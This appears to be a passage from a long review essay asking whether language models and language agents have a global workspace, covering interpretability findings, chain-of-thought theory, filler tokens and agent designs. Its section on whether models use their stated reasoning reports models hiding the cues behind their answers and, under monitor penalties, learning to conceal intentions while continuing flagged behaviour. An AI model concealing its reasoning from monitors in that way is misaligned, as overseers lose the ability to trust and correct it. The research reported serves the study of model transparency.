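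where ℓ is the layer and m is the layer at which accuracy has risen halfway. The index is β, the steepness of the rise. It averaged 130.0 for standard transformers and 68.7 for two versions of Mamba, which has no attention and instead carries a running summary of the text forward. In a control with 11 of the models, randomly shuffling the correct answers reduced the average from 113.1 to 11.8, so the index does respond to real information about language.

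But ignition, as the theory predicts it, is an abrupt response to a gradual change in the strength of the stimulus, and a steep curve across layers does not show this. The index would be high even if a property appeared suddenly at one layer while its clarity rose and fell smoothly with the quality of the input. Rahbar varied the input by masking different amounts of the text, and predicted that clearer text would produce steeper curves. It did not do so consistently, and several models had their steepest curves when much of the text was missing. The prediction that larger models would have steeper curves also failed.

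These numbers call for caution. Nearly a quarter of the fitted curves reached the maximum value of 300 that Rahbar allowed, although excluding them slightly widened the gap between transformers and Mamba. The smaller Mamba model scored 111, higher than the smallest GPT-2 at 105. By the paper's formula, most of the rise takes 4.39/β layers. For a β of 130, that is 0.03 of a layer, which is too narrow to measure with probes that test only whole layers. The values make more sense if depth runs from 0 to 1, as it does in the paper's graphs. Most of the rise would then take a little less than one layer in a 24-layer transformer with a β of 130, and about four layers in a 64-layer Mamba with a β of 68.7. The index may show that attention makes information about a text appear more abruptly, but it adds little to the evidence for ignition.

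There is better evidence that the model's task affects what enters the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the same passage after two questions. When they asked for the next word, the model correctly continued with an adjective, but "adjective" did not appear in the lens. When they asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage. The model must have used the grammatical information both times, but the word for it entered the J-space only after the second question.

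Huang and Wang found the same kind of selection with images. For the same picture, a question about an object made different concepts readable inside the model than a question about its colour. They saw this pattern in models of several sizes from different families. They also examined a model at several stages as they trained it to connect images with language. Concepts became readable early in training, but the model learned to select them reliably only later, so selection seems to be a separate skill. They did not test whether entry is all-or-none.

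These results give some support to GWT-4, the condition that what enters the workspace next should depend on the system's current state. The reasoning experiments also give it some support, since replacing one intermediate result changes the next. However, Gurnee and colleagues do not yet know which mechanism puts information into the J-space, so it's hard to say whether contents compete for a limited number of places or each circuit writes what the task requires.

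### How widely the contents spread

To test for broadcast, Gurnee and colleagues examined how strongly the network's own weights respond to lens vectors. They started with the feed-forward part of each layer. For a direction v of length 1, they calculated

gain = size of the next layer's feed-forward output for v ÷ its typical size for a random direction.

If random directions usually produced an output of length 0.2 and the vector for "allergy" produced one of length 2, the gain for "allergy" would be 10. The gain of lens vectors was about 1 before the workspace band, rose to roughly 10 within it and fell again in the last layers. For comparison, the researchers also tested the directions in which single units of the previous layer write their output, and their gain stayed near 1 throughout.

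They repeated the test with features found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal vectors into simpler parts. The features that overlapped most with the J-space had the highest gain, while gain stayed near 1 for those in the bottom half for overlap. In the early layers of the band, the features with the most overlap had a higher gain than the lens vectors themselves. This suggests the lens only approximates the directions the network uses.

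A high gain shows a strong response, but not how many circuits respond, since one very sensitive circuit could produce the same figure. A further analysis partly addresses this, because it found that directions close to the J-space connect to more individual feed-forward units, and more strongly. The gain is also only an approximation, because the response to a direction in ordinary use depends on what else the vector contains.

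Feed-forward parts cannot move information between token positions, so the researchers looked for attention heads that carry J-space contents through the text. They scored every head in the workspace band on its gain, calculated in much the same way, and on how faithfully it copied concepts. If a head receives "allergy", its output should resemble "allergy" more than "pasta" or "guest". For each concept, a head scored 1 if it preserved the right concept best, ½ if that concept ranked second, ¼ if it ranked fourth, and so on. The researchers averaged these values and subtracted the head's average for random directions, so a head that copies everything would score zero.

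They then ranked all the heads on both measures and kept the worse of each head's two ranks, so a head that came 3rd for gain and 40th for copying counted as 40th. They called the best 1 percent "broadcast heads". To see whether lens vectors were special, the researchers searched in the same way for heads that relay other sets of directions, including a copy of the lens vectors rotated to point elsewhere with the angles between them unchanged. None of the other sets that lay mostly outside the J-space had heads that scored comparably well. Removing the broadcast heads also makes the model much worse at reporting an injected thought.

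Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long offer a more mundane explanation for part of this. The lens picks out directions that have a large average effect on the model's later output, so one would expect them to influence many of the computations in between. They also note that the scores for attention heads are averages, so a head could score well while relaying only some lens vectors or relaying them imperfectly. They would find the evidence more convincing if single heads carried most of the J-space with high fidelity.

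The J-space would fail GWT-3 even if every later circuit could read it. Like the whole residual stream, it would fail because information doesn't flow from later layers back to earlier ones within a forward pass. The workspace band begins more than a third of the way up the model, and the J-space affects the layers below that band only through the token the model outputs.

### Modules and recurrent loops

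Broadcast to all modules also presupposes that there are modules. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence that the processing outside the J-space consists of separate units with specific functions. This makes GWT-1 the least tested of the four conditions and leaves GWT-3 partly undefined. If a model consists of many overlapping circuits, only some of which read the J-space, nobody can say what share would have to read it for the broadcast to count as global.

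In models that process images, an obvious candidate for a module is the vision encoder, a network that analyses the picture before the language model receives it. Huang and Wang could read concepts such as "bicycle" from inside the encoder, so it does substantial processing on its own. They also tested 100 questions with an image that contained the answer, a sentence that named it, both or neither. Either source made the answer easier to read from inside the language model. For a question about a skateboarding move, "grind" rose from ninth place to first with either the photograph or the sentence. Vision and language therefore seem to deliver their results in a common format, as a workspace requires.

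But the encoder receives no feedback. It finishes processing the picture before the model combines its output with the question, so a question about colour cannot make the encoder process the picture again with a focus on colour.

Recurrent loops in the brain make such a second look possible. Gurnee and colleagues accept that a forward pass has no direct counterpart to these loops or to the long-range connections between cortical areas. They describe depth and token position as a transformer's two time dimensions, and Dehaene and Naccache suggest that either dimension might partly compensate for the missing loops and connections.

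A transformer's layers can replace a loop for a fixed number of steps. Some researchers treat the layers as an unrolled recurrent network, and the arithmetic experiment showed that they can perform steps in order. But each layer normally has its own weights, so a skill the model learned only in an early layer is unavailable later in the forward pass.

Generating successive tokens creates a real loop, because the model reads what it has written and processes it from the first layer up. Attention can also carry J-space contents from one position to higher layers at later positions. This may help explain why the same concept stays near the top of the lens across neighbouring positions, much as a recurrent loop would keep it active. Attention can pass on a richer internal state than the written token, which carries only one word or part of a word, but it cannot return that state to the early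 layers as the token does with its content.

One of Rahbar's models, the 3.5-billion-parameter Huginn, applies the same block of layers repeatedly before it outputs a token, so the block can process its own earlier results. Under the criteria in Butlin and colleagues' 2023 assessment, this would count as algorithmic recurrence. Huginn's ignition index was 111.0 across its layers, below the average for standard transformers, but 234.8 across its repetitions. If the index is reliable here, information settles abruptly across the repetitions but not across the layers. This suggests that depth and recurrence are not fully interchangeable, even if both allow a model to compute in steps.

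### A privileged set, a privileged stream and a workspace

Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long do not object to calling the J-space a global workspace, but they think the name can cover claims of very different strength. They distinguish between a privileged set of representations, a privileged stream and the full workspace the theory describes.

A privileged set requires only that some representations are available for report, reasoning and control while most are not. The researchers consider the evidence for this strong, citing the swaps, the model's ability to maintain a representation of a concept while copying a sentence, and the contrast between flexible and routine tasks.

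A privileged stream requires these representations to be linked. They might compete for limited space, so that what is already there influences what enters next. They might also affect the rest of the network through shared mechanisms that other representations do not use. Without such links, the model could have one group of accessible representations for arithmetic and another for creative writing, which barely influence each other and reach the output by different routes. The lens would pick up both groups, since both lead to words, and they would look like one space.

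The evidence for a stream is suggestive. The capacity limit implies competition, but the lens may miss some of what the workspace holds. Multi-step reasoning shows that earlier contents affect later ones, but not that all current contents jointly influence what comes next. The broadcast heads are a shared mechanism, but the averages don't show how much of the J-space these heads serve. It would help to fill the J-space with one kind of content and check whether this keeps out an unrelated kind. The test that combined arithmetic with another concept comes close to this and found some interference.

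A full workspace requires a stream that also connects specialised modules and sends the same information to all of them. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long consider it an open question whether language models have one, because their circuits may not form modules, and the J-space's wide influence doesn't show that it sends information to every part of the system. They add that the textbook picture may oversimplify even the human brain, since neuroscientists still dispute whether it works this way.

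If the J-space is only a privileged set, it cannot be used to defend the claim that flexible problem solving needs a global workspace, because a set of accessible intermediate results is close to what any multi-step computation requires. A stream would be a more substantial discovery, because its parts would have to work together, but only a full workspace would match the architecture that the theory says is necessary.

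### Dehaene and Naccache's more favourable reading

Dehaene and Naccache are much more willing to see a workspace. They call the discovery a landmark and conclude that the J-space meets their criterion of global availability, meaning that the system can select information and use it flexibly for many purposes. They also see early signs of self-monitoring, such as the word "damn" appearing in the lens after the model was told to suppress a thought and failed.

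Some of the parallels they draw are functional, such as the division between deliberate reasoning and routine processing, and others are structural, such as the similarity between the wide connections of lens vectors and the long axons of workspace neurons. They were also struck that a few lens tokens stand out sharply while most stay near zero. Dehaene has argued that human conscious thought relies on discrete symbols, and a continuous network that imitates such symbols would be expected to show this pattern.

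Dehaene and Naccache's commentary is well informed, but it is not an outside replication. They helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, and they exchanged drafts and questions with Anthropic while the work was in progress. Their first draft objected that nobody had demonstrated all-or-none entry and that 25 concepts seemed too many for a workspace. The experiments with mixed countries and word lists then partly addressed these objections. Dehaene and Naccache now suggest that the J-space may hold a single "state of mind" that many tokens describe, and they still consider it unclear whether its limits resemble those of the human workspace.

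They list several other differences from the brain:

- The neuronal theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons, whereas the J-space is a set of directions in units that also carry everything else. Recordings from the prefrontal cortex hint that brains may use overlapping codes too.
- A brain stays active without any input, and this spontaneous activity changes in sleep and under anaesthesia. A language model only responds to input, although it can continue from its own output.
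- A model can attend to all the earlier text in a conversation at once, so its relation to the past is unlike human memory. It also forms no lasting memories of the conversation, because its weights do not change.
- It has no body that could signal pleasure or pain, and no brain-stem system that controls wakefulness. Its sense of self is therefore likely to be very different, if it has one.

Dehaene and Naccache regard the lack of dedicated neurons as largely irrelevant to whether machines can have conscious processing, because their theory is about computation. Much of their disagreement with Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long comes from how they apply the theory. They treat broad availability to later circuits as close enough to broadcast. But they also define conscious processing as sending selected information to "all receiving processors", and Claude's early layers do not receive it.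 They can avoid this problem by counting only processors that come after the workspace, but this leaves out the feedback to sensory areas that their account of ignition relies on.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* sorts such differences by which of five levels of a system they matter at: its behaviour, its computations, its physical causal structure, its organisation as a living organism or its relation to its environment. Theories of consciousness disagree about which level is decisive. In the paper's illustrative calculations, the probability that current language models are conscious ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how much weight each level gets and how one reads the evidence. The paper presents this range as a sign of how sensitive the answer is to assumptions, not as an estimate.

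Those calculations concern experience, but the necessity claim concerns problem solving, so only the levels of behaviour and computation matter for it. Claude's lack of a body or special neurons therefore doesn't count against a workspace, but its lack of a path back to the early layers does, because this limits which processes can use a result once the model has found it.

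## Whether written reasoning serves as a workspace

During a forward pass, a model's late layers cannot send a result back to its early layers. But the model can write the result as text, and each token it writes goes through the whole network, starting at the first layer, on the next pass. Developers now train most frontier models to write at length before they answer, sometimes for thousands of tokens. This intermediate text, called a chain of thought, may supply the feedback that the J-space lacks.

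### The loop through the text

Suppose the dinner host asks a model what to serve instead of walnut pesto and tells it to think in writing first. The first forward pass might yield the token "Pesto", and the next pass reads that token along with her request. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, define this loop in a form equivalent to

text₀ = the prompt,
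textₖ₊₁ = textₖ followed by f(textₖ),

where f is the transformer, which takes a text and returns the next token. After a few dozen rounds, the text might read "Pesto contains walnuts, so it is out. There are tomatoes in the fridge. A sauce takes forty minutes."

Written reasoning comes much closer to global broadcast (GWT-3) than the residual stream does. If the model works out at layer 60 that pesto is unsafe, layer 5 can use that conclusion once it is in the text. The loop also avoids the equivocation that Simon and Long found in the case for the residual stream, because modules confined to single layers now receive information back and the text is clearly separate from all of them. However, the model does not process the host's original words again, so its internal states at "walnut" stay as they were before it reached its conclusion. To reconsider the word in light of that conclusion,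 it has to write the word again and process the new copy.

The loop also gives the model control over the order of its steps, as GWT-4 requires. The model can write "Does she like tomatoes?", answer in the next few tokens and use that answer to choose its next question. It can return to the same question repeatedly until its context window is full. The loop doesn't help the model meet GWT-1, because the same network reads and writes every token, and it remains unclear whether that network's circuits count as specialised modules.

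### A narrow entrance to a large store

GWT-2 requires a small store with a bottleneck in front of it. Written reasoning has a very tight bottleneck. If the vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most

log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits,

so 17 yes-or-no questions are enough to identify it. A residual stream vector as wide as GPT-3's has 12,288 numbers. At 16 bits each, that makes 196,608 bits, nearly 12,000 times as much as the token. Most tokens carry far less than the maximum, because choosing a token with probability p conveys only −log₂ p bits. If the model gives "tomato" a probability of 0.5, picking it adds one bit.

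Token choice is also all-or-none. If "basil" came second with a probability of 0.3, the text does not show that it was nearly chosen. This resembles a single content entering the workspace more than anything in the residual stream does, but it happens because the software has to pick one token, not because contents inhibit each other.

However, a chain of 10,000 tokens can hold up to 166,000 bits in total, and all of it stays available until the model reaches its length limit. The host's thoughts about the oven, by contrast, fade when she turns to the shelf.

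The bottleneck is also wider than the figure of 17 bits suggests, because later positions can attend to the internal states of earlier ones as well as to the words. For each position, GPT-3 stores a key and a value of 12,288 numbers each at every one of its 96 layers, or about 2.4 million numbers in total. The software could recompute these states from the text, but they hold results that the text doesn't state. For example, they may contain information about basil even though the text mentions only tomatoes.

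A model's stored states can influence only higher layers at later positions, whereas a written token carries its content back to the first layer. The model can therefore pass a lot of information up to higher layers but only a little back to the first, which makes a large difference to what it can compute.

### Why written steps add computing power

Imagine five jars on the host's shelf, A to E, and a list of instructions for rearranging them. Each instruction has five numbers, which specify where the jar for each place comes from. The instruction (2, 3, 1, 5, 4) puts the jar from place 2 in place 1, the jar from place 3 in place 2, and so on. Three instructions in a row give:

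start: A B C D E
after (2, 3, 1, 5, 4): B C A E D
after (1, 4, 3, 2, 5): B E A C D
after (5, 1, 2, 3, 4): D B E A C

Jar D ends up first. Each arrangement depends on the one before it, so someone who writes them all down needs only one easy step per instruction, however long the list is. A network that must answer in a single pass has to fit the whole calculation into a fixed number of layers.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on this kind of problem. The models solved it well when they wrote out intermediate steps, but without them they were right only about 20 percent of the time, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. To test whether the steps helped only by giving the models more to learn from, the researchers trained other models with the same intermediate arrangements as targets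 but did not have them write the arrangements out before answering. Those models did much worse. Adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7 is a problem that a network can solve in parallel, and even shallow models could do it for fairly long inputs without written steps.

The researchers also proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and T written steps can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can. In the proof, each token records the output of one gate. On the next pass, attention fetches the two values that the next gate needs, and the feed-forward part combines them. Writing the result down returns it to the first layer, so the model needs only enough layers to compute one gate at a time.

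Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much power different amounts of writing add to a transformer. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, about 10 steps for 1,000 tokens, the transformer gains little at most. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can track any system with a fixed number of states, such as the shelf with its 120 possible arrangements. If it grows as a polynomial, such as the square or cube of the length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Computer scientists usually consider these problems tractable, although running a large model for so many steps would often be impractical.

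These results use idealised transformers, and the limits on a single pass rest partly on widely accepted conjectures. They also concern inputs that grow without limit. A deep network could shorten the jar problem by merging instructions before applying them to the jars. The last two instructions combine into (5, 1, 4, 3, 2), which turns B C A E D into D B E A C. Repeatedly merging instructions in pairs would reduce 1,000 of them to one in 10 rounds, which a model with 96 layers might have room for if it learned the method. The proofs show that suitable weights exist but don't establish that training would find them.

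The proofs also do not involve modules, selection or competition. A transformer gains this power because it can write down a result and then process it again starting from the first layer. The results therefore support the claim that hard problems need enough sequential steps, which is weaker than the claim that they need a workspace.

The practical benefits of written reasoning follow the same pattern. *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, a meta-analysis of more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models, found large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, written reasoning barely improved accuracy unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. If the text were a general workspace, it should help with every kind of unfamiliar problem. But many exam questions test recall more than flexibility, and developers had not trained most models of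 that period to reason at length.

### How far models get in one pass

Researchers often test unwritten reasoning with "two-hop" questions, which require a model to find one fact and use it to find another. For example, a model asked which country held the Summer Olympics in Scarlett Johansson's birth year needs to find the year first. But it might instead guess "United States" because it has often seen those words near her name. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in the training data.

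Researchers can also rule out memorised answers by teaching models invented facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models that had learned two invented facts could not combine them without writing out their reasoning, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) made the test easier by putting all the facts in the prompt. It gave three people's birth years, stated that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them, and asked when someone in the second group was born. None of the models, which had up to 8 billion parameters and had trained on up to a trillion tokens, reliably beat the one-third accuracy expected from guessing among the three years. These models are tiny by frontier standards, so the result shows how slowly the ability emerges but doesn't show that larger models lack it.

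When a model fails a two-step question, it has often already found the first fact. Studies reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) show that a model can identify this intermediate fact correctly while its higher layers fail to use it. Biran and colleagues examined one possible reason in a study summarised in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026). They found the intermediate fact in early layers and the second step in later ones. When they copied a late internal state back into an earlier layer, the model corrected up to 66 percent of its wrong answers. A model cannot move a result back to an earlier layer within an ordinary forward pass, but it can do so by writing the result down.

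Frontier models do better but are still unreliable. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on three-hop questions without written reasoning, and Brauer and colleagues report that it answered 18 percent correctly. Models of that generation could do much better when they wrote out their steps. Newer models may have improved on the 18 percent figure.

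How much unwritten reasoning a model can do also depends on its design. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) shows how to calculate an upper limit on this. Opaque serial depth is roughly the longest sequence of operations a model can perform without passing through something people can read, such as a written token. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood define a version of this measure that developers can calculate before training. Across models that anyone can download, this measure closely followed the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. If the same is true of closed models, rapid progress on hard problems probably comes much more from written reasoning than from longer unwritten chains, although models can also learn to use the same layers better.

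### Reasoning behind meaningless tokens

If a model reasons with its text, replacing the text with dots should remove the benefit of writing it. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reviews experiments in which this was true of two earlier models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, which gained nothing from such filler. The paper also showed that filler can match written reasoning on certain tasks, but the small transformers it tested needed special training to use it.

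Brauer and colleagues found that two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, benefit from filler without such training. They placed dots, letters or a counting sequence between a question and the space for the answer. The tasks included adding the atomic numbers of two elements, such as tungsten and carbon, giving the last letter of an Indian state's capital, and solving a short system of equations.

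| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled numbers | 21% and 24% | 27% and 36% |
| Letter of a recalled name | 61% and 70% | 69% and 75% |
| System of equations | 31% and 61% | 18% and 36% |

Greenblatt saw a similar effect in Gemini 3 Pro, whose accuracy on three-hop questions rose from 18 to 34 percent with 300 counting tokens. But another large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved only slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition.

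The text of the dots contains no information about the problem, so the benefit has to come from the internal states at those positions. To confirm this, the researchers took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. When they replaced the stored keys and values at one question's dots with those from the other, the other question's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13 percent of cases. Because the two rows of dots looked identical, this is direct evidence that the wide route between positions carries content that the text does not show.

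Filler tokens such as dots give a model more positions at which to work in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. A dot takes no result back to the first layer, so the number of layers still limits how many operations can build on each other. When DeepSeek added two recalled numbers, the first number was readable inside the model at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

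The researchers compared filler dots with a written solution on the equations. With dots, the intermediate results appeared at the same depths as in a single pass, but spread over more positions. When DeepSeek wrote out its steps, each result appeared inside the model just before the position where it wrote that result. Writing therefore changes how the model organises the work, and each step exists internally before the text makes it available to the whole network.

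### Whether models use the reasoning they state

Written reasoning can help a model and still misrepresent how it reached its answer. Suppose the host mentions that her brother would choose risotto. The model recommends risotto and cites only cooking time as the reason, although it would have recommended soup without her remark.

Brauer and colleagues review several experiments of this kind. Turpin and colleagues built a bias into the examples that came before a question, and found that models wrote plausible reasoning that did not mention it. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found apparent rationalisations even with ordinary questions with no planted bias. Chen and colleagues (2025) gave hints to models trained to reason at length. In many of their tests, when the models relied on a hint, they acknowledged it less than 20 percent of the time, although the rate was much higher in others.

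These results show that the text omits causes of the answer, but not that it has no effect on the answer. A model doesn't need to write about a hint in the prompt to use it, so one would expect the text to be least reliable in these cases. Emmons and colleagues argue that the text is more reliable when a task is too hard to do without writing. Models then struggle to hide their reasoning from a monitor unless they get substantial help. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model on synthetic problems and found that it used its written intermediate results.

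Training can weaken this connection. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that if developers strongly penalise a model for reasoning that a monitor flags, the model may learn to conceal its intentions and continue the behaviour.

People also give false accounts of their own thinking. In their 2026 commentary, Dehaene and colleagues mention choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has switched the option they picked, and invent explanations that do not match how they decided. They compare this to language models, which explain an addition by describing a method that has little to do with the one they used. They think people can accurately introspect mostly on slow, step-by-step computation. By that standard, an unfaithful explanation does not rule out a workspace. But the steps a model writes before answering a long problem are more relevant to written reasoning than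 its explanations of quick sums.

Even accurate text may include only part of the content a model can use. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It wrote only the numbers, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as it progressed, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness".

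### Loops that do not pass through words

If the text serves as a workspace because it carries results back to the first layer, words may not be essential. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that, for part of its reasoning, feeds the last layer's output vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token.

Such a vector can carry thousands of numbers instead of 17 bits. If "tomato" and "basil" are both promising, the vector can carry both into the next step. This design keeps the feedback that GWT-3 requires but loses the bottleneck that made written reasoning an attractive example of GWT-2. If it succeeds, that would suggest that the feedback matters more than the bottleneck.

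Models that revise a whole block of text several times, such as DiffusionGemma, raise a similar issue to those that add one token after another. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that the upper limit on the model's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if people cannot interpret what one pass hands to the next, but only 1.1 times if they can. The computation is the same in both cases, so the difference reflects only whether people can read it. Readability matters for supervising a model, but a workspace only has to make its contents available to the system's own processes.

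### A workspace or a notebook

Written reasoning arguably serves as a workspace because it returns a selected result to every layer and lets the model choose its next step in light of that result, for as many rounds as the problem needs. The residual stream and the J-space cannot do this. Writing out the steps also protects a model's arithmetic when researchers suppress its J-space, which suggests that text can take over part of the J-space's job.

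But a notebook can also do this for a person. If the host multiplies 347 by 86 on paper, the paper holds the partial results and makes the calculation possible, but nobody would say her workspace is on the page. She has to read the digits before she can combine them. The model also has to read its text, and the operations that turn one line into the next happen inside the network. The model can find intermediate facts and plan a rhyme without writing either down. Neither the page nor the model's text has the small capacity expected of a workspace.

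The comparison with paper is imperfect because the host can keep a digit in mind and return to it a moment later without writing anything. Her brain has internal loops, whereas a standard transformer can bring a late result back to its early layers only by writing it out. The text therefore serves some of the functions that recurrent connections serve in a brain.

For short problems, written reasoning is better described as a notebook than as a workspace, because the model combines facts internally and the text may be little more than commentary. For long problems, the strongest candidate for a workspace is the loop formed by the J-space and the text. The J-space holds a few results that many later circuits can use, and the text carries selected results back to the start of the loop. Defenders of the claim that flexible problem solving needs a global workspace can call this loop a workspace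 only if they allow one to consist of a small internal store and a large external record. The theory describes a single limited store, and neither part of the loop fully matches that description.

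## Whether language agents have a workspace

A language agent is a program that records what has happened, selects which parts of the record a language model reads on each call, and turns the model's replies into actions. This program could provide a workspace even if the network itself has none. In *A Case for AI Consciousness*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) argue that existing agents almost have a workspace and that a few simple changes to their software would complete it.

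They read global workspace theory as a theory of experience, so they conclude that such an agent would have experiences if the theory is true. They assume it would also have access consciousness, which is what matters for problem solving. Their argument is therefore relevant to the necessity claim even for people who doubt that software can feel anything.

### Which features of the human workspace are essential

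The theory describes people, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini first have to decide which features of the human workspace a machine would need to share. Earlier lists of conditions differ. For example, Butlin and colleagues require limited capacity. Juliani and colleagues don't, but they do require that the set of modules can change over time.

One way to choose between such lists is to consider what a workspace is good for. Drawing on Baars, the two philosophers name four benefits: separating important information from unimportant, keeping the system's picture of the world coherent, coordinating specialists on one problem, and catching errors. They see no reason to require a feature that contributes to none of these. For example, they think a system could act coherently without the abrupt neural ignition that Dehaene's version of the theory describes.

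They also use thought experiments in which they change one feature of a conscious being and judge whether it would still be conscious. If someone's working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand, they think she would still be conscious, and of far more, so a small capacity cannot be essential. They doubt that she would lose consciousness if she gained a module that could send information to her workspace but receive nothing back, so they don't require broadcast to reach every module.

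They end up with four conditions, which they consider necessary and sufficient:

1. The system contains modules that process information in parallel.
2. The modules' representations compete to pass through a bottleneck into a workspace, and both the modules and the current state of the workspace influence which ones succeed.
3. The workspace maintains and manipulates these representations, including in ways that make them more coherent with each other and over time.
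4. The workspace broadcasts the results to sufficiently many modules.

The thought experiments are less helpful for questions about function. A person with room for ten thousand items in her workspace would presumably still be conscious, but that doesn't tell us whether she would solve problems in the same way. The benefits of a workspace are more relevant, although the list of them comes from the theory itself, and another architecture might provide the same four.

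### The agents of Smallville

The two philosophers start from a design that Park and colleagues published in 2023. Its agents are characters in Smallville, a text-only simulated town. A program runs each character by calling the language model GPT-3.5. The program stores the character's observations, beliefs, desires and plans in one long file, the memory stream, and the model scores each entry for importance.

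The file soon becomes unmanageably long, so a retrieval function ranks the entries by a weighted sum of their importance, recency and relevance to the current circumstances. Only the highest-ranking entries influence what the character does. The program also has the model generate and answer general questions about the character's recent experiences, such as what a friendship means to the character, and adds the answers to the file. At the end of each day, the model uses the file to plan the next one.

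The memory stream resembles a workspace in that it connects perception with action and its contents are continually reworked. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that Smallville's characters are probably not conscious, because a single file handles everything that separate modules should do. Every observation also enters the file without competing for a place, so the only bottleneck occurs when information leaves it.

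They propose splitting the file into three modules, for perception, for beliefs, and for desires and plans, and connecting all three to a central workspace. A new "competition function" would regularly select 50 items to enter the workspace: the 10 most salient observations and the 40 beliefs, desires and plans that rank highest on importance, relevance and recency. The language model would stay the same.

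### One cycle from observation to action

Suppose an agent of this kind plays the dinner host, with all the numbers divided by ten. Five items can enter the workspace each round, and one place is for an observation. The agent has just observed that a window is open, that its phone is at 80 percent, and that a guest has messaged to say she is allergic to nuts. The perception module rates the message as the most salient, so the message enters the workspace.

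Meanwhile, the other two modules have assigned importance scores to their own contents. If each of the three scores runs from 0 to 1 and all have equal weight, the competition function calculates

total = importance + relevance + recency.

| Item | Module | Importance | Relevance | Recency | Total | Enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve pasta with walnut pesto at eight | Desires and plans | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.4 | Yes |
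| There are tomatoes in the fridge | Beliefs | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.0 | Yes |
| The pesto contains walnuts | Beliefs | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.6 | Yes |
| This guest liked the tomato soup | Beliefs | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.3 | Yes |
| My brother's birthday is in March | Beliefs | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | No |
| Learn to play the piano | Desires and plans | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | No |

So far, the agent has parallel modules and a competition for entry, as the first two conditions require. The modules influence the outcome through importance and salience, while relevance is meant to represent the influence of what the agent is currently doing. The brother's birthday has the highest importance in the table, but it loses because it has nothing to do with dinner.

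The program then gives the five winning items to the language model, which detects that the plan conflicts with the allergy and replaces the pesto with tomato sauce. The third condition requires this kind of processing for coherence. To meet the fourth, the workspace sends the information about the allergy to the belief module and the new plan to the module for desires and plans. When the agent starts chopping tomatoes, the workspace reports this to both modules so that they can update their records. In the next round, a belief about cooking times for tomato sauce will have a better chance of entering the workspace.

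Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add an optional "refresh function" for readers who think information should keep competing for its place in the workspace. It could, for example, discard any older item that scores below the new items' median. If the allergy message scored 2.7 on the same scale, the median of the five new items would be 2.0, and an older thought about candles with a score of 1.5 would be discarded.

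The design has two gaps, both easy to close. First, the competition function, as its creators define it, receives only the contents of the three modules. The program must also use the workspace's contents to calculate relevance if the workspace is to influence what enters next. Second, the perception module receives nothing from the workspace. "No nuts" changed how the human host saw the jars on her shelf, but this agent would rate a jar of pesto just as it did before. The philosophers' own conditions allow this, but the 2023 assessment by Butlin and colleagues requires broadcast to input modules too. A designer could meet that requirement by sending the current goal to the perception module.

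This favourable verdict on agents is compatible with the earlier negative one on bare transformers, because they concern different systems. Unlike a single forward pass, an agent can return a late result to the first layer, because its program can store it and include it in the next call. The two philosophers also apply looser standards for capacity and broadcast, but this matters less, since a slightly modified version of their agent could probably meet the stricter standards.

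### One model in every role

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the three modules can be distinct even if the same language model rates the observations, draws conclusions from the beliefs and revises the plans. In their view, it makes no difference whether an agent uses one model, several models or some hand-written code, because a stored sentence counts as a belief or a desire depending on how the program uses it. "There is tomato sauce for dinner" is a belief if the agent relies on it as a fact, and a desire if the agent tries to make it true. A computer can also run several copies of a model at the same time, so modules that share a model can still work in parallel.

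This reply probably meets the theory's loose standard for modules, but it creates a problem for the claim that flexible problem solving needs a workspace. According to the theory, the brain needs a workspace because its specialists have different skills and little direct access to each other's results. Three copies of a language model have the same skills, and each lacks the others' information only because the program withholds it. If a designer put all the information into one prompt, a workspace would have no coordination problem to solve, at least until the prompt became too long.

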